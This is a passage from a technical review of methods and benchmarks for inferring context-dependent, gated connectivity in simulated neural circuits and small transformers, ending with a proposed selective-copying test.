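*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, the February 2026 study that averaged the Jacobian over eleven probe states, provides a more realistic test. Its simulated fish has a circuit of 36 recorded units that turns visual motion into swimming, and influence in it depends on context in two ways. The first eight units update at a rate of 0.01 per step while the fish rests and 0.002 while it swims, so their activity has a half-life of 69 steps at rest and 346 during a swim. Four other units receive a signal through a soft AND gate, $\min(0.8\,a, b)$, where $a$ comes from the opposite side of the brain and $b$ from the same side.

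The study's connectivity score does not measure either effect. It sets external inputs to zero, including the signal that indicates swimming, so a model that always used the resting rate would not score lower. In each probe state, all units have the same value $s$, so the gate outputs $\min(0.8s, s) = 0.8s$. At every probe state above zero, the gate's derivative is therefore nonzero only with respect to $a$. A model that replaced the gate with $0.8\,a$ would match the true circuit in ten of the eleven states.

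A second score in the same study does compare contexts. The circuit starts from each of 37 artificial states and runs for 256 steps, once at rest and once during a swim. By the end, the first eight units retain 8% of their initial activity at rest and 60% during a swim, so a model with a single rate would fail. The score tests the AND gate less well because one starting state activates all units equally and the others activate one unit each, so $a$ and $b$ never differ while both are active. Sampling states from the recording and comparing Jacobians separately for rest and swimming would test both effects.

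The study's main results still matter for fixed-lag models because they show that accurate prediction can be poor evidence of correct connections. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and revised the code of candidate models, found one that predicted activity almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods. But that model got the connections wrong and failed on a new kind of visual stimulus. A search that also used information about which connections existed, but not their strengths, produced a model with less than a thirtieth of the connectivity error.

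The researchers also ran the true circuit without its visual input. It predicted worse than repeating the last observed values, because activity in the circuit decays without input. An analyst who fits a VAR to activations but leaves out the network's input could reject the correct model for the same reason.

### Benchmarks with more than one graph

Most benchmarks for inferring links from time series use one graph per system. Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023), in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, simulated 160 networks of spiking neurons and compared linear Granger causality with the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict the activity. The two methods did about equally well with 5 or 10 neurons, and the transformer did better with 20 or 40. Every connection kept a constant strength, and Lu and colleagues describe changing connectivity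 as a challenge for later work.

Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalCompass*, ran eleven methods more than 110,000 times on data that violated the methods' assumptions. Deep-learning methods did best overall in most cases. In the main test of nonstationarity, only the noise variance changed. They report the same main conclusions in an appendix where the coefficients of a linear system change over time, but their score measures only agreement with a single graph, not when each link is active. For the published results, they chose the settings that scored best against the true graph, which an analyst of an unknown network cannot do.

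A method can score well against a single graph while failing completely to track context. Suppose ten units have ten links in each of two regimes, five of them shared. A method that always reports all 15 links will always include five that are absent from the current regime. Its standard ranking score, the probability that a true link ranks above an absent one, is still 0.97 in both regimes. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) report in *Mask2Cause* that their own method behaves this way, returning roughly the union of the regimes' graphs when the links switch. They present the union as useful for screening, which is reasonable, but it does not show which links are active at each step.

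Their method predicts each target's variance as well as its mean, which is relevant to gates. On simulated links that affect only the variance, it ranked every true link above every absent one. A version trained on squared error alone scored 0.52, close to chance. The link in the random-sign example also affects only the variance if the analyst has not recorded the sign.

Some recent work does score several graphs. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) generates data from regimes with different graphs and measures the errors in the graphs and the accuracy of the regime labels. It also tests methods that are given the true regimes, which separates mistakes about the links from mistakes about the context. The regime numbers are arbitrary, since *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) proves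 that the graphs can be recovered only up to a reordering. A score computed at each step avoids this problem, because each step gets the coefficients of its inferred regime, whatever that regime's number.

These data come from equations with chosen graphs, not from trained networks. *JEDI* (2026) uses a recurrent network trained on a memory task with four phases, but it tests whether a method finds the network's fixed points in each phase, not whether the method finds its links.

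The easiest improvement would be to rescore Lorenz 96, a benchmark that *CausalCompass* and many other tests already include. In Lorenz 96, the derivative of unit $i$'s rate of change with respect to unit $i-1$ is $x_{i+1} - x_{i-2}$. This influence constantly changes size and sign, and researchers can compute its true value at every step from the simulated data.

### Transformers with known circuits

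For testing attention, the best candidates are transformers that implement a known program. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. The compiled model does exactly what the program specifies, but it is unlike a trained model because most of its weights and activations are zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to implement known circuits. During training, they copied activations from one input into a run on another and required the transformer to respond as the intended circuit would. They also penalized any effect on the output from components outside the circuit. Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit for choosing the correct name in a sentence. The models' weights are much closer to those of ordinary trained transformers than the weights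 Tracr produces.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods that intervene on a model or compute its gradients. They did not test inference from recordings, and their reference answer is again fixed, since a component either belongs to the circuit or does not. But because the program is known, researchers can work out which earlier tokens affect each output on each input. In the program frac_prevs, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that meet a given condition. Every earlier token has an influence of $1/t$ at position $t$, so the influence at a lag of 3 is 0.2 at position 5 and 0.01 at position 100. In the name-choosing circuit, the relevant distance depends on where the repeated name appears. Testing a method on both would show whether it can distinguish effects of position from effects of content.

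The training controls components outside the circuit only for inputs like those in the training task. On other inputs, those components may affect the output, in which case the reference answer would be incorrect.

### What a decisive test would contain

No published test compares fixed-lag, conditioned and switching methods on gated networks. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs) and ungated ones, all with 12 recurrent units, to remember three facts and report them after a delay. Zeroing the units that carried a given fact harmed memory of that fact more than memory of the others. Information sometimes moved from one unit to another during the delay. Their method identifies important units but does not identify the links between them.

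Selective copying would make a good test. In this task, a network reads a stream of values, of which only a few are marked, and has to reproduce the marked ones later. A one-cell version shows what to expect. Let

$$c_t = (1-m_t)\,c_{t-1} + m_t\,x_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = q_t\,c_t,$$

where $x$ is a stream of independent values with variance 1. The mark $m_t$ and the recall cue $q_t$ each equal 1 in a random 10% of steps and 0 otherwise. The cell $c$ stores the latest marked value, and the output $o$ reports it on cue.

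A pooled one-lag fit to the cell gives coefficients of 0.9 on its old content and 0.1 on the new value. It explains 82% of the cell's variance, but its score $S$ is 0 for both influences because its coefficients are the same whether or not the cell writes. Fitting the steps with and without a mark separately gives coefficients of exactly 0 and 1. A switching model with two regimes should recover the same coefficients without being given the marks.

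The result changes if the recording contains only $x$ and $o$. The output then copies from a random distance, and the pooled coefficient at lag $k$ is $0.01 \times 0.9^{k-1}$. All lags together explain 0.5% of the output's variance. Conditioning on the cue raises this share to 5%, and the remaining variance depends on where the last mark was. A fair test therefore has to vary which units the analyst sees.

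A trained network will probably spread each value over many cells, so the full test needs trained LSTMs, GRUs, state-space models and small transformers as well as this hand-built one. It would also need:

- a control network with constant gates, on which the fixed-lag model should win
- a decoy unit that correlates with the source only at marked steps and affects nothing, to provoke the false links that pooled fits produce
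- the same recordings for every method, at lengths from a thousand steps to a million, with settings chosen on other networks
- versions of the conditioned method that receive the right gate, a token label, or an irrelevant unit, and a switching model that receives the true regimes
- trivial baselines, such as the true average influence. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark with nine fixed graphs, includes two simple regressions for this purpose and checks how much accuracy methods lose when all series have the same variance.

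After fitting, the experimenter would change how often marks occur. If half of the steps have a mark instead of a tenth, the pooled coefficient on $x$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the coefficients for marked and unmarked steps stay at 1 and 0. If a method has recovered the mechanism, its estimates for each context should not change.

For each method, the test should report the step-by-step score and the share of true links among the first hundred or so that would be selected for intervention. A pooled VAR could have a poor step-by-step score and still match the other methods on the share of true links. It would then be the better choice for an analyst who only wants to know where to intervene, since it needs the least data.
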